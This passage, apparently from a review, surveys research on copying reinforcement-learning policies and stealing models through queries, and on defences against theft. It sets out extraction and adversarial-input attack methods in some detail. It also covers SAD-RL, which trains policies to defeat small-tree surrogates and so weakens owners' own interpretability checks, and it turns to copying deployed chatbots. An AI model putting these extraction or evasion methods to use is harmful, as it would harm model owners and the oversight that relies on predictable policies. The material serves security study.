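The size measure overstates the size of ordinary trees. For each leaf, it counts every feature plus the leaf's depth, although each question in a tree involves only one feature. The Mountain Car tree, listed at 185, has about 26 leaves and can be written down with fewer than 80 numbers. ORCAID's copy is still smaller, at 24. For the half-cheetah, the ordinary tree needs fewer than 2,000 numbers, compared with 3,215 for ORCAID's copy. ORCAID's copy is therefore larger on that task, though it has better accuracy and return.

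On two tasks, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested slanted cuts without the linear formulas. With at most four regions, an ordinary tree for Swimmer earned 19% of its target's return. Slanted cuts with a fixed action in each region earned 83%, and adding linear formulas raised this to 90%. For Pendulum, the corresponding figures were 54%, 65% and 88%. Most of the gain in return came from the slanted cuts for Swimmer and from the formulas for Pendulum. The researchers did not report errors for this test.

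As with discrete actions, a closer match doesn't always mean a better return. On the inverted pendulum, ORCAID's error was twice the ordinary tree's, but their returns were about the same. On the double pendulum, Cubist and ORCAID had equal errors but very different returns. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute this to small deviations that build up over an episode, which matter a lot when one stick balances on top of another.

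Curved cuts can reduce the number of regions further. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020), a cart-pole copy with about two rules of about three terms each agreed with its target in 91.45% of test states and earned the maximum return. A linear formula is much less suitable for choosing between separate actions. Linear regression did worst in most cases among the three kinds of surrogate that Qian and colleagues tried on games and LunarLander, perhaps because joystick moves have no natural order from low to high.

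### Smooth forces and abrupt switching

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) copied a cart-pole policy that sets a continuous force between −3 and 3. Their decision tree has a depth of at most seven, so it can produce at most 128 different forces. It kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes, matching the target policy's perfect return.

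The two controllers nevertheless behaved very differently. The target held the pole almost still with small, smooth corrections, while the tree kept switching abruptly between left and right pushes. This happens when the leaves on either side of upright push in opposite directions. Each push sends the pole back across the threshold, where it receives the opposite push, so it swings back and forth without settling. This doesn't reduce the reward in simulation, but Al-Tamari and Kadour note that it could quickly wear out a real motor. They report a swing of about 0.5 radians to each side, which must be a mistake, since the episode would have ended at 0.21.

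They also gave the tree an extra feature called pole urgency, equal to the pole's angle plus a constant times its angular velocity. The tree already had both quantities, so this feature adds no information. It only lets the tree represent a slanted boundary with a single question, which makes it a purer example of alignment than anything in the drone experiment. Al-Tamari and Kadour didn't train a tree without this feature or give a figure for how closely the forces matched, so its contribution is unknown.

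These experiments are evidence against using the number of features to predict how hard a policy is to copy. Features that matched the boundary or filled in missing information made copying easier, even when there were many more of them. The evidence that discreteness helps is weaker, because none of the experiments changed only discreteness. The drones would allow a cleaner test. Each of the 128 codes stands for a fixed list of numbers, so one could copy the same policy twice, giving the tree the codes once and the lists once. The policy and the information would be identical, so any difference in fidelity would come from the form of the features.

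## Attempts to steal policies in the laboratory

The researchers who copied policies for drones, robots and game players in the experiments above had trained those policies themselves or downloaded them, so they could record the states each policy visited and, in some cases, read its estimates of future reward. Someone who copies a policy without the owner's consent may have no simulator, may not know how the owner trained the policy, and may see only the chosen action, without scores for the alternatives. They may not even know what the inputs represent. If a controller accepts 17 unlabelled numbers, one could be an angle between −0.2 and 0.2 and another a temperature between 0 and 400.

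### Thieves with a simulator

In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) made an early attempt to steal policies for cart-pole. They observed policies trained with DQN, A2C and PPO, recording 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so 1,000 steps may cover only two episodes. The copier couldn't choose the states, but could see the rewards and had a replica of the environment.

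Behzadan and Hsu trained a network on the recorded steps and then let it practise in the replica. A network can learn to balance a pole from practice alone, so it is hard to tell how much each copy learned from the target. They don't report fidelity and instead judged the copies by how well these helped an attacker disrupt the original. They say the 100,000 training steps they show were too few to reach an optimal policy.

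Chen and colleagues also gave the copier the environment, but withheld the training method, the network's structure and the action scores. Their copier first guesses the training method from the target's behaviour. For this step, they trained 250 cart-pole policies, 50 with each of five methods, and recorded 50 sequences of actions from each policy. A classifier trained on these sequences identified the right method 82.4% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. They split the sequences at random, so sequences from the same policy probably appeared in both the training and the test data, which would make the test easier. But the classifier was still right 72% to 80% of the time on new policies trained with altered settings.

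The copier then trains a copy with the same method, alongside a second network trained to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the target's. The copy improves as its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the target's. Chen and colleagues repeated this process until a copy earned as much reward as the target, which took two attempts in one example.

Some of these policies choose their actions at random with certain probabilities, so the researchers compared probabilities instead of single actions. For a PPO policy, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was below 0.05 in 97% of states. This is a looser standard than 97% fidelity, because the paper's formula gives a divergence of only about 0.04 when the target pushes left 60% of the time and the copy 40%. More convincingly, the copy was about as close to the target as a second sample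 of the target's own actions, while a policy trained separately with the same method was much further away. The copy had therefore learned this particular policy's behavior and not just how to balance a pole.

Chen and colleagues used Pong elsewhere in their study, but they tested how closely the copies matched the original policies only on cart-pole. A three-node tree was enough for VIPER's version of that task, so success there is weak evidence that complicated policies are easy to steal. Chen and colleagues also found that copies rarely earned high rewards when they were trained with a different method from the original policy. This is probably a limitation of their imitation technique, because decision trees have copied cart-pole policies well despite being trained by a different method.

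They estimate that the imitation step takes about as much work as training a new policy from scratch, and the 250 practice policies add to that. A thief who has the simulator and the rewards therefore saves little or nothing on training, but does get a copy that behaves like one particular target.

### Unlabelled inputs

In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) studied a copier that has no simulator, no rewards and no knowledge of the inputs. It submits a list of numbers and receives a list of motor commands between −1 and 1. The target policies controlled three simulated robots. The one-legged Hopper has 11 input features and 3 motors, while Walker2D and the half-cheetah each have 17 features and 6 motors.

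A copier in this position has to guess which states to query, and guessing too widely wastes queries. If the true range of each feature is half as wide as the guess, only one random query in 131,072 falls inside all 17 true ranges. If the guess is too narrow, the copier misses states that matter.

The attack improves its guess in rounds:

1. Draw states from a guessed distribution, which has a mean and a spread for each feature, and record the target's actions.
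2. Train a copy on these answers.
3. Train another network to distinguish the target's actions from the copy's.
4. Shift the guess towards the states where the difference is easiest to detect, and start again.

At the end, the copier returns to the guess that was hardest to imitate and uses a reserved part of the query budget there to train the final copy. The reasoning is that a trained policy behaves in a complicated way in the states it was trained for and more simply everywhere else, so the states where it is hardest to copy are probably the ones where it normally operates.

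### Why familiar states are harder to copy

To test this idea, Zhuang and colleagues took the true mean and spread of every feature for each robot and made 600 shifted versions of the distribution, moving each mean by up to four standard deviations. They drew 100,000 queries from each version, trained a copy on the answers in a single pass and measured its error. The policies were generally easier to imitate further from the states the robots visited. The rank correlation between the copy's error and the distance from the true distribution was −0.84 for Hopper, −0.78 for Walker2D and −0.81 for the half-cheetah, where −1 would mean that the error always fell as the distance grew.

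Their explanation is that the policy gets too little training outside its usual states to develop complicated behaviour there. The networks' form may also contribute. Along any straight line leading away from the familiar states, each ReLU unit in the first layer crosses its threshold at most once, and after some distance the whole network is linear up to its final step, which squeezes every motor command to between −1 and 1. Most commands far from the familiar states are therefore close to full force in one direction, and a copy can learn such a nearly constant output very quickly.

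This need not conflict with the finding of Cohan and colleagues that linear regions were about as dense along paths of random actions as along the trained policy's own path. A robot that moves at random still reaches only physically possible states, whereas the shifted distributions contain combinations of angles and speeds that the robot might never reach. A count of linear regions also ignores the squeezing, which can make two different regions produce practically the same action.

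A copy can therefore have high fidelity on random inputs and still be wrong on most inputs that occur in practice. Suppose a driving policy steers hard left when the car is more than a meter to the right of the lane's center, steers hard right when it is more than a meter to the left, and chooses among several gentle corrections in between. If a copier queries random positions up to 100 meters on either side, a decision tree with two leaves matches the policy in 99% of them. But the tree is always wrong in the middle two meters, which a competent driver almost never leaves.

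Of the theft experiments described here, the test with 600 distributions comes closest to varying complexity on purpose. It kept the target, the features and the number of queries the same and changed only the part of the policy being copied. However, Zhuang and colleagues inferred complexity from the copy's error and didn't measure it separately. A simple but steep rule, such as a motor force that rises quickly with an angle, would also produce larger errors than a constant rule after a single pass of training.

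### How well the thefts worked

This table gives the copy's return as a percentage of the target's, averaged over five runs:

| Queries | Hopper | Walker2D | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 55% | 32% | 31% |
| 5 million | 98% | 36% | 40% |
| 10 million | 96% | 97% | 40% |
| 25 million | 91% | 98% | 66% |
| 50 million | 97% | 97% | 64% |

The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for Hopper at 2 million queries and 12 for the half-cheetah at 50 million. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure for the half-cheetah after 50 million queries as 47%.

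Without a way to improve the guess, extra queries could make the copy worse. On Hopper, the copy trained with the best fixed guess earned 70% of the target's return with 5 million queries, but soon fell below 25% as the number of queries grew. A narrower fixed guess did well on Hopper with 35 million queries but was less consistent across query budgets. Zhuang and colleagues also adapted a method for stealing image classifiers, which looks for inputs where the copy and the target disagree. It failed because there are practically unlimited disagreements outside the true range, and the method kept finding more of them without reaching the states that mattered.

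When the researchers instead gave the copier an approximation of the true distribution of states, ordinary supervised training was enough to steal the policies. Much of the protection in this experiment therefore came from the copier not knowing which states to query. An owner who publishes a controller's typical sensor readings could lose that protection without revealing anything about the policy itself.

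Unlike the attack with the simulator, this one can save computing time. It took up to two hours on one graphics card, while training the targets took 12 hours to two days. The queries may take longer, since at 100 per second, 5 million take about 14 hours and 50 million take almost six days, during which the owner might notice the attack.

The main experiments used copies with the same layers and units as the targets, so they are better evidence about finding states than about compression. Zhuang and colleagues also tried copies with half as many units per layer and copies with more layers. These estimated the visited states about equally well, but their returns varied more, probably because small errors build up over an episode.

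### State size in the theft experiments

Walker2D and the half-cheetah have the same number of features and motors, and their target networks had the same design. Yet the Walker2D copy ended at 97% of its target's return and the half-cheetah copy at 64%, so the number of features can't explain the gap.

Part of the reason may be that the half-cheetah's usual states were harder to find. Zhuang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how poorly the guess matched the visited states. The divergence started at 19.6 for the half-cheetah and 3.9 for Walker2D, and after 50 million queries it had fallen to 4.7 and 0.7. The half-cheetah's policy may also have been more complicated. It earned 12,035, far more than the half-cheetah policies copied by VIPER and by Ringer and Tokic, although the simulator versions may differ.

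Zhuang and colleagues also stole three policies for a simulated robot arm, which independent contributors had published online. With 50 million queries, 3 million of them reserved for the final copy, they got these results:

| Task | Features | Divergence at the end | Share of target's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 12 | 2.2 | 100% |
| Pick up and place an object | 25 | 1.9 | 80% |
| Slide an object to a target | 24 | 1.3 | 23% |

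The two tasks with almost the same number of features had very different results, and the sliding task had the worst copy despite the best estimate of the visited states. The robot in that task acts mainly at the start and then waits for the object to arrive, so most of the states the thief learns from are unimportant. VIPER's weights would emphasise the first push, but this thief can't calculate those weights.

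In the pick-and-place task, reserving 3 million queries instead of 1 million raised the share from 41% to 80% with the same total budget. The thief apparently benefited more from extra answers in roughly the right states than from a better estimate of where those states were. The arm experiments also gave the thief unrealistic help, because its starting guess was built from the true means and spreads, which a real thief would not know. The default guess happened to be good already, so the researchers made a worse one by shifting the true means by three standard deviations and keeping the true spreads.

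These six tasks only happen to differ in state size and complexity. Neither the researchers here nor those behind the other theft experiments in this section changed the number of features while keeping the policy the same. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes research on the security of reinforcement learning in general as comparatively limited.

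Some indirect evidence on the effect of state size comes from copying simulators instead of policies. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training data from the states that agents visit gave better copies than data spread evenly over all states. The advantage was clearer in environments with many dimensions than in small ones. This fits the arithmetic for random queries, since visited states usually make up a smaller share of the space as features are added. But this comparison is also between different environments.

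A larger state may make a policy harder to steal even when the policy is simple. The counting bound implies that extra features require few additional queries, but it assumes the copier can draw states from the right distribution. A copier who has to discover that distribution must find a range for every feature, including those the policy ignores.

### Recovering a controller's weights

An attacker who knows the owner's goal can work out which networks the training might have produced, instead of training a copy on the target's answers. Sajid, Shen and Shoukry (2023) tried this on very small networks in *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers*. They wanted a copy whose action stays within a fixed distance of the target's in every state, a much stricter standard than a high return.

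The assumptions are correspondingly strong. The thief knows the network's structure and has a version of the training objective that is accurate to within a known error, which requires approximate knowledge of the rewards and of how the system moves. Sajid and colleagues also assume that training stopped at a point where small changes to the weights no longer improve the objective. Before observing the target, the thief searches for every such point and keeps them all as candidates. The thief then watches the target and discards any candidate whose actions differ too much from those observed.

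For a pendulum with three state variables and a network with 11 adjustable numbers, the search produced 2,047 candidates. After 150 observed actions, between 1 and 13 candidates remained, with an average of 4.24 over 25 runs. In one example, a remaining candidate stayed within 0.037 of the target's action in every sampled state. For a car in a valley, with two state variables, 9,136 candidates shrank to an average of 6.13. The allowed error there was 0.55, more than a quarter of the whole range if the force runs from −1 to 1, as in the standard version of the task.

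The attack needs only 150 observations, compared with millions of queries in *Stealthy Imitation*, but the thief starts with far more knowledge and relies mostly on a search done before the first observation. That search quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Trying only two values for each weight means 2,048 combinations for 11 weights but over 10³⁰⁰ for 1,000 weights. The size of the target network therefore limits this attack even if the policy's decision boundary is simple, whereas a thief who trains on the target's answers can ignore the redundant parts of a large network. The two tasks differ in their dynamics, rewards and networks, so comparing them doesn't show how complexity affects the result.

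### Uses of a stolen policy

If a thief wants only a working substitute, the copy can be judged by its return, and by that measure the thefts of the Hopper and Walker2D policies nearly succeeded. A working substitute can also lack the original's marks of ownership. Chen and colleagues trained cart-pole policies to give prearranged responses in five states that never occur in normal use, so that an owner could later identify a stolen copy. Copies of these policies earned the same reward as the originals in the ordinary environment but didn't reproduce the responses, because normal behaviour contains no information about them.

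A copied policy can also be used to predict what a controller or an opponent will do next, which is the aim of Sajid and colleagues. This use depends directly on fidelity in the states the target visits, and predicting several steps in a row requires high fidelity. If a copy is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts ten actions in a row correctly 74% of the time. At 90% fidelity, it does so only 35% of the time.

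A copy can also help an attacker find adversarial inputs, which are states altered slightly so that the policy chooses a different action. The attacker can use the copy's weights to find a small change that fools the copy, then try the same change on the original. Whether it works depends on how closely the copy's decision boundary matches the original's near the states the policy encounters.

Behzadan and Hsu counted how often such changes carried over from the copy to the original in an episode of 500 steps:

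| Steps observed | DQN target | A2C target | PPO target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 22 | 75 |
| 2,500 | 78 | 151 | 113 |
| 5,000 | 175 | 156 | 174 |

More observations helped with every target. However, the attacker tries a change on the original only after finding one that fools the copy. The counts depend on both how often such a change exists and how often it also fools the original, so the increase could come from either.

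Behzadan and Hsu also trained an attacker to choose when to interfere with what the target sees, using the copy to find the worst action the target could take. Interfering about 6 to 11 times per episode reduced the target's score by 478 to 491 points out of a possible 500. Copies based on 1,000 steps were almost as useful as those based on 5,000. But the researchers assumed that every interference produced the intended action. Cart-pole also has only two actions, so an attacker who can see which way the target pushes doesn't need a copy to know the alternative.

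Chen and colleagues found that in Pong, adversarial inputs transferred to the target more often from copies trained with the target's own method than from policies trained with other methods. They don't report a comparison with separately trained policies that used the same method, so the advantage may come from knowing the method rather than from copying the behaviour.

A complex boundary doesn't necessarily protect a policy against this kind of attack. Representing parity takes an enormous decision tree, but changing any single feature changes the action, so an attacker can disrupt such a policy without copying it.

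### Equally faithful copies can differ

Two copies with the same fidelity can make different mistakes. Of the two simplified brakes described at the beginning, one missed a necessary stop and the other stopped needlessly. Two copies that each agree with the target in 96% of states can disagree with each other in up to 8% of states.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied such differences in stolen classifiers. They stole models that predict people's income, employment or changes of address from census data, diagnose diseases from medical images, or classify the tone of financial news. For each stolen copy, they made thousands of variants by switching off a small random share of its units and compared the variants' predictions.

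On chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the target in about 96% of cases, and even the variant furthest from the original copy differed from it in less than 4.4% of cases. But in 30% to 74% of cases, depending on the attack and the share of units switched off, at least one variant gave a different answer from the copy. For the financial news, fidelity stayed between 92% and 95%, while the share of cases where at least one variant differed from the copy rose from about 14% to as much as 87%.

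The percentages are large partly because there were many variants. If 100 variants each disagreed with the copy in a random 4% of cases, at least one would disagree in about 98% of cases, and the X-ray experiment used 5,000 variants at each setting. The measured share is lower because the disagreements cluster in the same uncertain cases. The disagreement between two individual models is more relevant to someone who steals a single copy. In the income task, this disagreement reached 8% to 10% for the most different variant, even when few units were turned off.

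Baltz and colleagues also compared the variants' predictions for white and Black people. The gap between the two groups varied considerably from variant to variant in the income and employment tasks, but less in the task about moving home. A thief, or an auditor working with a copy, could therefore reach a different conclusion about the target's fairness depending on which variant they had.

These were classifiers, and the variants all came from small changes to one stolen copy, so the experiment doesn't show how much separately stolen policies would differ. Sajid and colleagues give a small example with policies. In one run with the car in the valley, three candidates stayed within the allowed error for all 150 observed actions. When the researchers sampled states from the whole space, only one exceeded the limit, in states the car hadn't visited in that run.

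## Policies changed to make them harder to copy

The theft experiments varied the copier's methods and left the target policies as their owners had trained them. Other researchers have changed the target policy so that copies of it turn out worse. If a policy becomes harder to copy while the task and the features stay the same, the difference must come from the policy.

### Training a policy against its own copy

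Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, built a copier into the training process. After each episode, their program fits a small decision tree to some of the episode's states and actions. It then tests the tree on other states from the same episode and lowers the policy's reward according to the tree's accuracy. The reward at the end of the episode is

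R = [(1 − λ) × R_task + λ × (1 − 2A)] × (H − T).

R_task is the outcome, from −1 for failure to 1 for success. A is the tree's accuracy, H is the maximum episode length, and T is the step at which the episode ended. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much unpredictability counts.

When the policy succeeds, the part in square brackets simplifies to 1 − 2λA. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the policy reaches its goal at step 20 of a possible 100. If the tree predicts half of the actions, the reward is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If it predicts a quarter, the reward is 48, and if it predicts three quarters, the reward is −16.

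In the first of two tasks, the policy crosses a grid to a randomly placed goal while an opponent who doesn't know the goal's location drops obstacles in the way. The state has 13 features, there are four moves, and the tree has a maximum depth of three, which allows eight leaves. In the second task, a minnow tries to cross an arena while a shark swims straight at it. The state has 12 features, and the policy sets two continuous numbers, for speed and change of heading. The tree has a maximum depth of seven, which allows 128 leaves, and its prediction counts as correct if both numbers are within 0.5 of the policy's.

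On the grid, Shymanski and colleagues trained nine policies with different values of the penalty weight λ. The tree's accuracy fell as λ rose. The policy with λ = 0.8 had the largest share of training episodes that were both successful and hard to predict, and at λ = 1 performance began to fall. They also trained four minnows, with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the one at 0.5 best combined success and unpredictability. The minnow trained without the penalty took a fairly direct route, while the one at 0.5 advanced briefly towards the shark, then weaved gently and got past it.

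The formula may explain part of this. At λ = 0.5, every success earns at least as much as every failure. At 0.75, a minnow that dies early earns a positive final reward if the tree predicts less than a third of its actions, so training can favor dying erratically over escaping predictably. The minnow also earned a reward at each step for being near the goal, which would partly offset this. On the grid, a policy that runs out of time has T = H and earns zero, so if that is the only way to fail, failure earns nothing even at a high weight.

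### Deception or randomness

A policy that acts at random is also hard to predict, so Shymanski and colleagues measured how random the actions were in each episode. Across all their policies, episodes with more random actions were harder to predict, with a correlation of about 0.50. The correlation fell to 0.017 after they controlled for λ.

This check is weak because if a higher λ makes a policy more random, and that randomness makes it harder to predict, controlling for λ hides the effect. Their second check is more convincing. They added noise to the ordinary minnow's actions until it was as random on average as the minnow trained at λ = 0.5. It still wasn't comparably hard to predict, so something other than randomness contributed to the effect.

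These experiments are good evidence that a task doesn't determine how easy its policies are to copy. Small trees predicted some successful policies much less accurately than others, even though the features, actions and rules stayed the same. However, Shymanski and colleagues trained only one grid policy per weight, so some of the differences between weights may be due to chance.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about a determined copier. A grid episode has at most 100 states, and a good policy finishes sooner, so the tree may learn from only a few dozen examples. By the counting bound, an eight-leaf tree with 20 yes/no features could need about 980. Someone who recorded 100 episodes might have several thousand examples and could fit a much larger tree. The policy may also have learned to exploit the trees' difficulty with slanted boundaries, which a small network could copy easily.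 Shymanski and colleagues kept the trees shallow to isolate the effect of the penalty, and they leave stronger copiers and adaptive opponents for future work.

### Two policies that mislead an imitator

In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) protected a pair of policies. The owner picks one of the two at random for each episode. An observer sees the states and actions but not which policy produced them. An ordinary copy therefore learns a blend of the two policies' actions in each state, which may work badly even though both policies work well. Training maximizes the pair's return minus 0.6 times the return of the blend.

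The task was to reach the corner of a 10-by-10 grid in as few steps as possible, with a limit of 100. Over five training runs, the pair took 16.2 steps on average and its copy took 44.3, although the copier had a million recorded steps. The best possible policy takes about nine steps, so this protection makes the owner's episodes about 80% longer.

The copy was a table with an entry for every cell, so it could represent any rule based on the current cell, but it had no information about which policy was running. A copier with a memory can often infer that from earlier steps in the episode. In preliminary tests against such a copier, Zhan and colleagues found only a minor gap between the pair and its copy. They conclude that an observer with a strong enough model should be able to imitate any policy.

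Even the gap for the simpler copier probably depends on the time limit. With unlimited data, the copy takes each action in each cell in the same proportions as the pair. If every episode ran until it reached the goal, the copy would on average visit each cell as often as the pair and take the same number of steps. Ordinary pairs behaved this way in the experiment, and their copies matched them to within 0.07 steps. The specially trained policies are an exception because they stay put in some cells near the goal until time runs out. One such episode can add as many as 100 "stay" actions to the recordings, while an episode that passes straight through the cell adds only one move there. An owner whose robot must never get stuck therefore couldn't use this method to make its policies harder to copy.

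### False answers outside the normal states

An owner can also leave the policy alone in its normal states and complicate its answers elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues tried this against their own attack, which locates a controller's normal states by searching for those where it is hardest to imitate. The defended controller returned a random action whenever a query fell outside the range of values that had occurred in training. This table gives the copy's return as a percentage of the target's after 50 million queries:

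| Robot | No defence | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | 101% | 7% |
| Half-cheetah | 47% | 4% |

The divergence between the attacker's guess and the true distribution of states fell by 75% to 83% without the defence and rose by 6% to 9% with it. Random actions are impossible to imitate, so the search no longer leads towards the normal states. With 17 features, nearly all of the attacker's early queries may also fall outside the range of at least one feature and return only noise.

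Zhuang and colleagues advise against leaving invalid queries unanswered, because that would reveal the valid range. But random answers can reveal it too. Their controllers always give the same action in the same state, so a copier could submit each state twice and discard those that get two different answers. The owner could respond by using a secret formula to compute each false answer from the state, so that the same state always gets the same answer. The copier could then compare very similar states, since a trained network usually gives them similar actions and the secret formula would not. Starting from one valid state, a binary search would find the limits of all 17 features in several hundred queries. The defence also does not stop a copier who already knows which states are normal.

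The defence may also make a robot less safe. Zhuang and colleagues argue that it doesn't reduce the policy's usefulness, because valid queries still get correct answers. But a robot that stumbles into a posture that never occurred in training would respond with random motor commands. An owner can avoid this by giving false answers only to outside queries and leaving the robot's own controller unchanged.

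### Ensembles of classifiers

The same idea appeared earlier in image classification. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a classifier that gives wrong answers to unfamiliar images. This lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell by less than 0.5%.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, made a classifier's answers to unfamiliar images discontinuous. They trained five networks to classify ordinary images correctly but disagree with one another on unfamiliar ones. A secret function of the image determines which network answers. This choice hardly affects the answers to ordinary images, but the answer to an unfamiliar image jumps whenever the function switches to another network.

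The copier sent 50,000 images from other collections and received a probability for each class. The table gives the accuracy of the copies on ordinary images. The last column is for a copier that knew about the defence and averaged the answers to five altered versions of each image, which took five times as many queries.

| Images | No defence | Five networks | Five networks, averaged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
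| Handwritten digits | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Clothes | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Using five networks gave little protection unless they were trained to disagree. When Kariyappa and colleagues trained five networks without encouraging disagreement, the copy reached 84.3% on the ten-class photographs, almost as high as with no defence. The defended classifiers lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy, though they needed five times as much training and storage.

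A larger copy did about equally well on four of the five sets and worse on the flower set. Extra size doesn't help because the jumps contain no information about ordinary images. The boundary is complex only where a copy can be accurate without matching it. Two other attacks started with a few real training images and altered them slightly, and the defence usually had much less effect on these attacks. On the clothing set, for example, one of them still produced a copy with 72.3% accuracy, compared with 73.3% without the defence.

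### Newer defences and attacks on them

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, object that most defences assume the copier's queries look unusual, though large models now learn from broad public data and a copier may have similar data. Their method, which resembles SAD-RL, trains a replacement for the target to give the same answers on ordinary images while making a simulated copier's errors as large as possible. The owner then deploys three replacements with different network designs and averages their answers.

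This defence lowered a copy's accuracy on the ten-class photographs from 87.4% to 40.7% when the attack used the probabilities, and from 84.7% to 71.0% when a different attack used only the chosen class. A policy that returns only an action is more like the second case, so the smaller drop is the better guide to how much such a defence would protect it. Cheng and colleagues report no loss of accuracy for ordinary users.

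When the owner returns only a class or an action, the simplest way to mislead a copier is to change some answers at random. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), which concerns networks that classify linked items, tested several attacks against an owner who changed 10% of the answers. The paper's own attack still did best. Honest users would also get the same wrong answers as the copier. If the owner makes a new random choice each time, the copier can undo much of the damage by repeating queries. With two possible answers, submitting each query five times and taking the majority reduces the share of wrong answers from 10% to 0.9%.

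*ADAGE* (2025) reports a defence for such networks that still worked when the copier repeated each query up to 200 times. It also suggests giving every repetition of a query the same noise, so that averaging can't remove it. But a copier can alter the query slightly each time, as in the smoothing attack described in *Neural Honeytrace* (2025). *BESA* (2025) presents an attack that first detects which defence the owner is using, then applies a generative model trained to restore the original answers.

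A defence that stops one attack may therefore fail against another. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this for language models in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, which compared ten defences under matched conditions. SAD-RL has so far been tested only against the kind of shallow tree it was trained to defeat.

### Making a model robust can make it easier to steal

If complexity makes a decision boundary harder to copy, simplifying the boundary should make copying easier. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) tested something close to this using adversarial training, in which the owner also trains the model to classify adversarial inputs correctly. Adversarial training tends to push the decision boundary away from ordinary inputs.

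They trained one ordinary network and eight adversarially trained ones to read house numbers from photographs. They then stole each with unrelated images, using the probabilities that the network returned. The table gives the copies' fidelity on a set of test images:

| Queries | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.5% | 59.7–65.8% |
| 25,000 | 72.0% | 72.6–78.7% |
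| 50,000 | 84.8% | 84.6–87.4% |

With 15,000 or 25,000 queries, all eight robust networks were easier to copy than the ordinary one. (Two of the eight have identical figures at both budgets, possibly because of a transcription error.) By 50,000 queries, most of the advantage had disappeared. Robustness seems to have reduced the number of queries needed more than it raised the fidelity a copier could eventually reach.

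This agrees with Green and Sheppard's finding that policies which withstood more noise were easier to copy, but Khaled and colleagues didn't measure the shape of the boundaries. Adversarial training also changes the probabilities, which may have become more informative to the copier for reasons unrelated to that shape.

If the boundary is responsible, a policy that withstands manipulated or noisy sensor readings is easier to steal. Adding boundaries among the normal states may make theft harder, but it also leaves more of those states close to a boundary, where a small sensor error can change the action. False answers outside the normal range avoid this problem, which may be one reason they reduced accuracy so little in the classifier experiments.

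### Secrecy and legibility

The case for keeping a policy secret is strongest when an opponent can benefit from predicting it. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a network defense program that always responds to a certain threat in the same way. An attacker who learns the response can plan around it. The researchers expect similar problems in competitive robotics and economic negotiation. In such cases, the owner benefits from lowering the fidelity of an opponent's copy, even if the copy would still earn a high return.

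The argument for legibility is that owners also need to predict their policies, often with the same small trees as the imagined opponent. Bastani and colleagues used tree copies to check their Pong controller, and Farooq and Iqbal used them to estimate their drones' collision risk. SAD-RL rewards a policy for making small trees less faithful, so such checks would reveal less about the original policy. Predictability also matters to people nearby, and Zhan and colleagues remark that nobody should deploy an unpredictable robot among humans.

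Some defences avoid most of this conflict because the owner knows something that the copier doesn't. The owner of a pair of policies knows which one is running and can check each separately. The owner of a controller that gives random answers to invalid queries knows the valid range, where the policy is as simple as before. But when a policy is trained to be hard for small trees to copy, a small tree describes it no more accurately for the owner than for anyone else, even though the owner can read the weights and run the policy as often as necessary.

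Deliberate randomness may be a better defence than complexity if the owner mainly worries about prediction. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that picks each move with equal probability is about as simple as a policy can be, but an opponent with a perfect copy still guesses the next move only a third of the time. The minnow's weaving, by contrast, might stop working once the shark had a good enough model of it. Randomness lowers the return whenever one action is clearly better than the others, so it is most useful in states where several actions are about equally good.

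## Copying of deployed language models

Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini also act partly at random, and their owners report large-scale attempts to copy them. Each runs on a language model, which extends a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a language model is treated as a policy, its state is the text so far and its action is the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the program samples one token according to those probabilities, and the text with that token added becomes the next state.

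A deployed language model's policy is too large to store as a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000ⁿ texts of n tokens, and each would need its own list of 50,000 probabilities. There are 2.5 billion texts of two tokens and about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Yet a model with 7 billion weights fits into 14 GB at two bytes per weight. The policy is therefore compact if the surrogate may be a large neural network like the target. This does not guarantee that an outsider could find a good copy through queries. For example, a policy based on a secure cipher also has a short description, but no feasible computation can learn it.

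Randomness also makes fidelity harder to measure. If a model continues some text with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, two samples from it agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Theorists therefore compare the probabilities, often by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. A copy that continues with "yes" and "no" equally often is at a distance of 0.1 from this model.

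### Rank

One kind of structure that would make copying feasible is low rank. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to four continuations of four histories (a history is the text so far):

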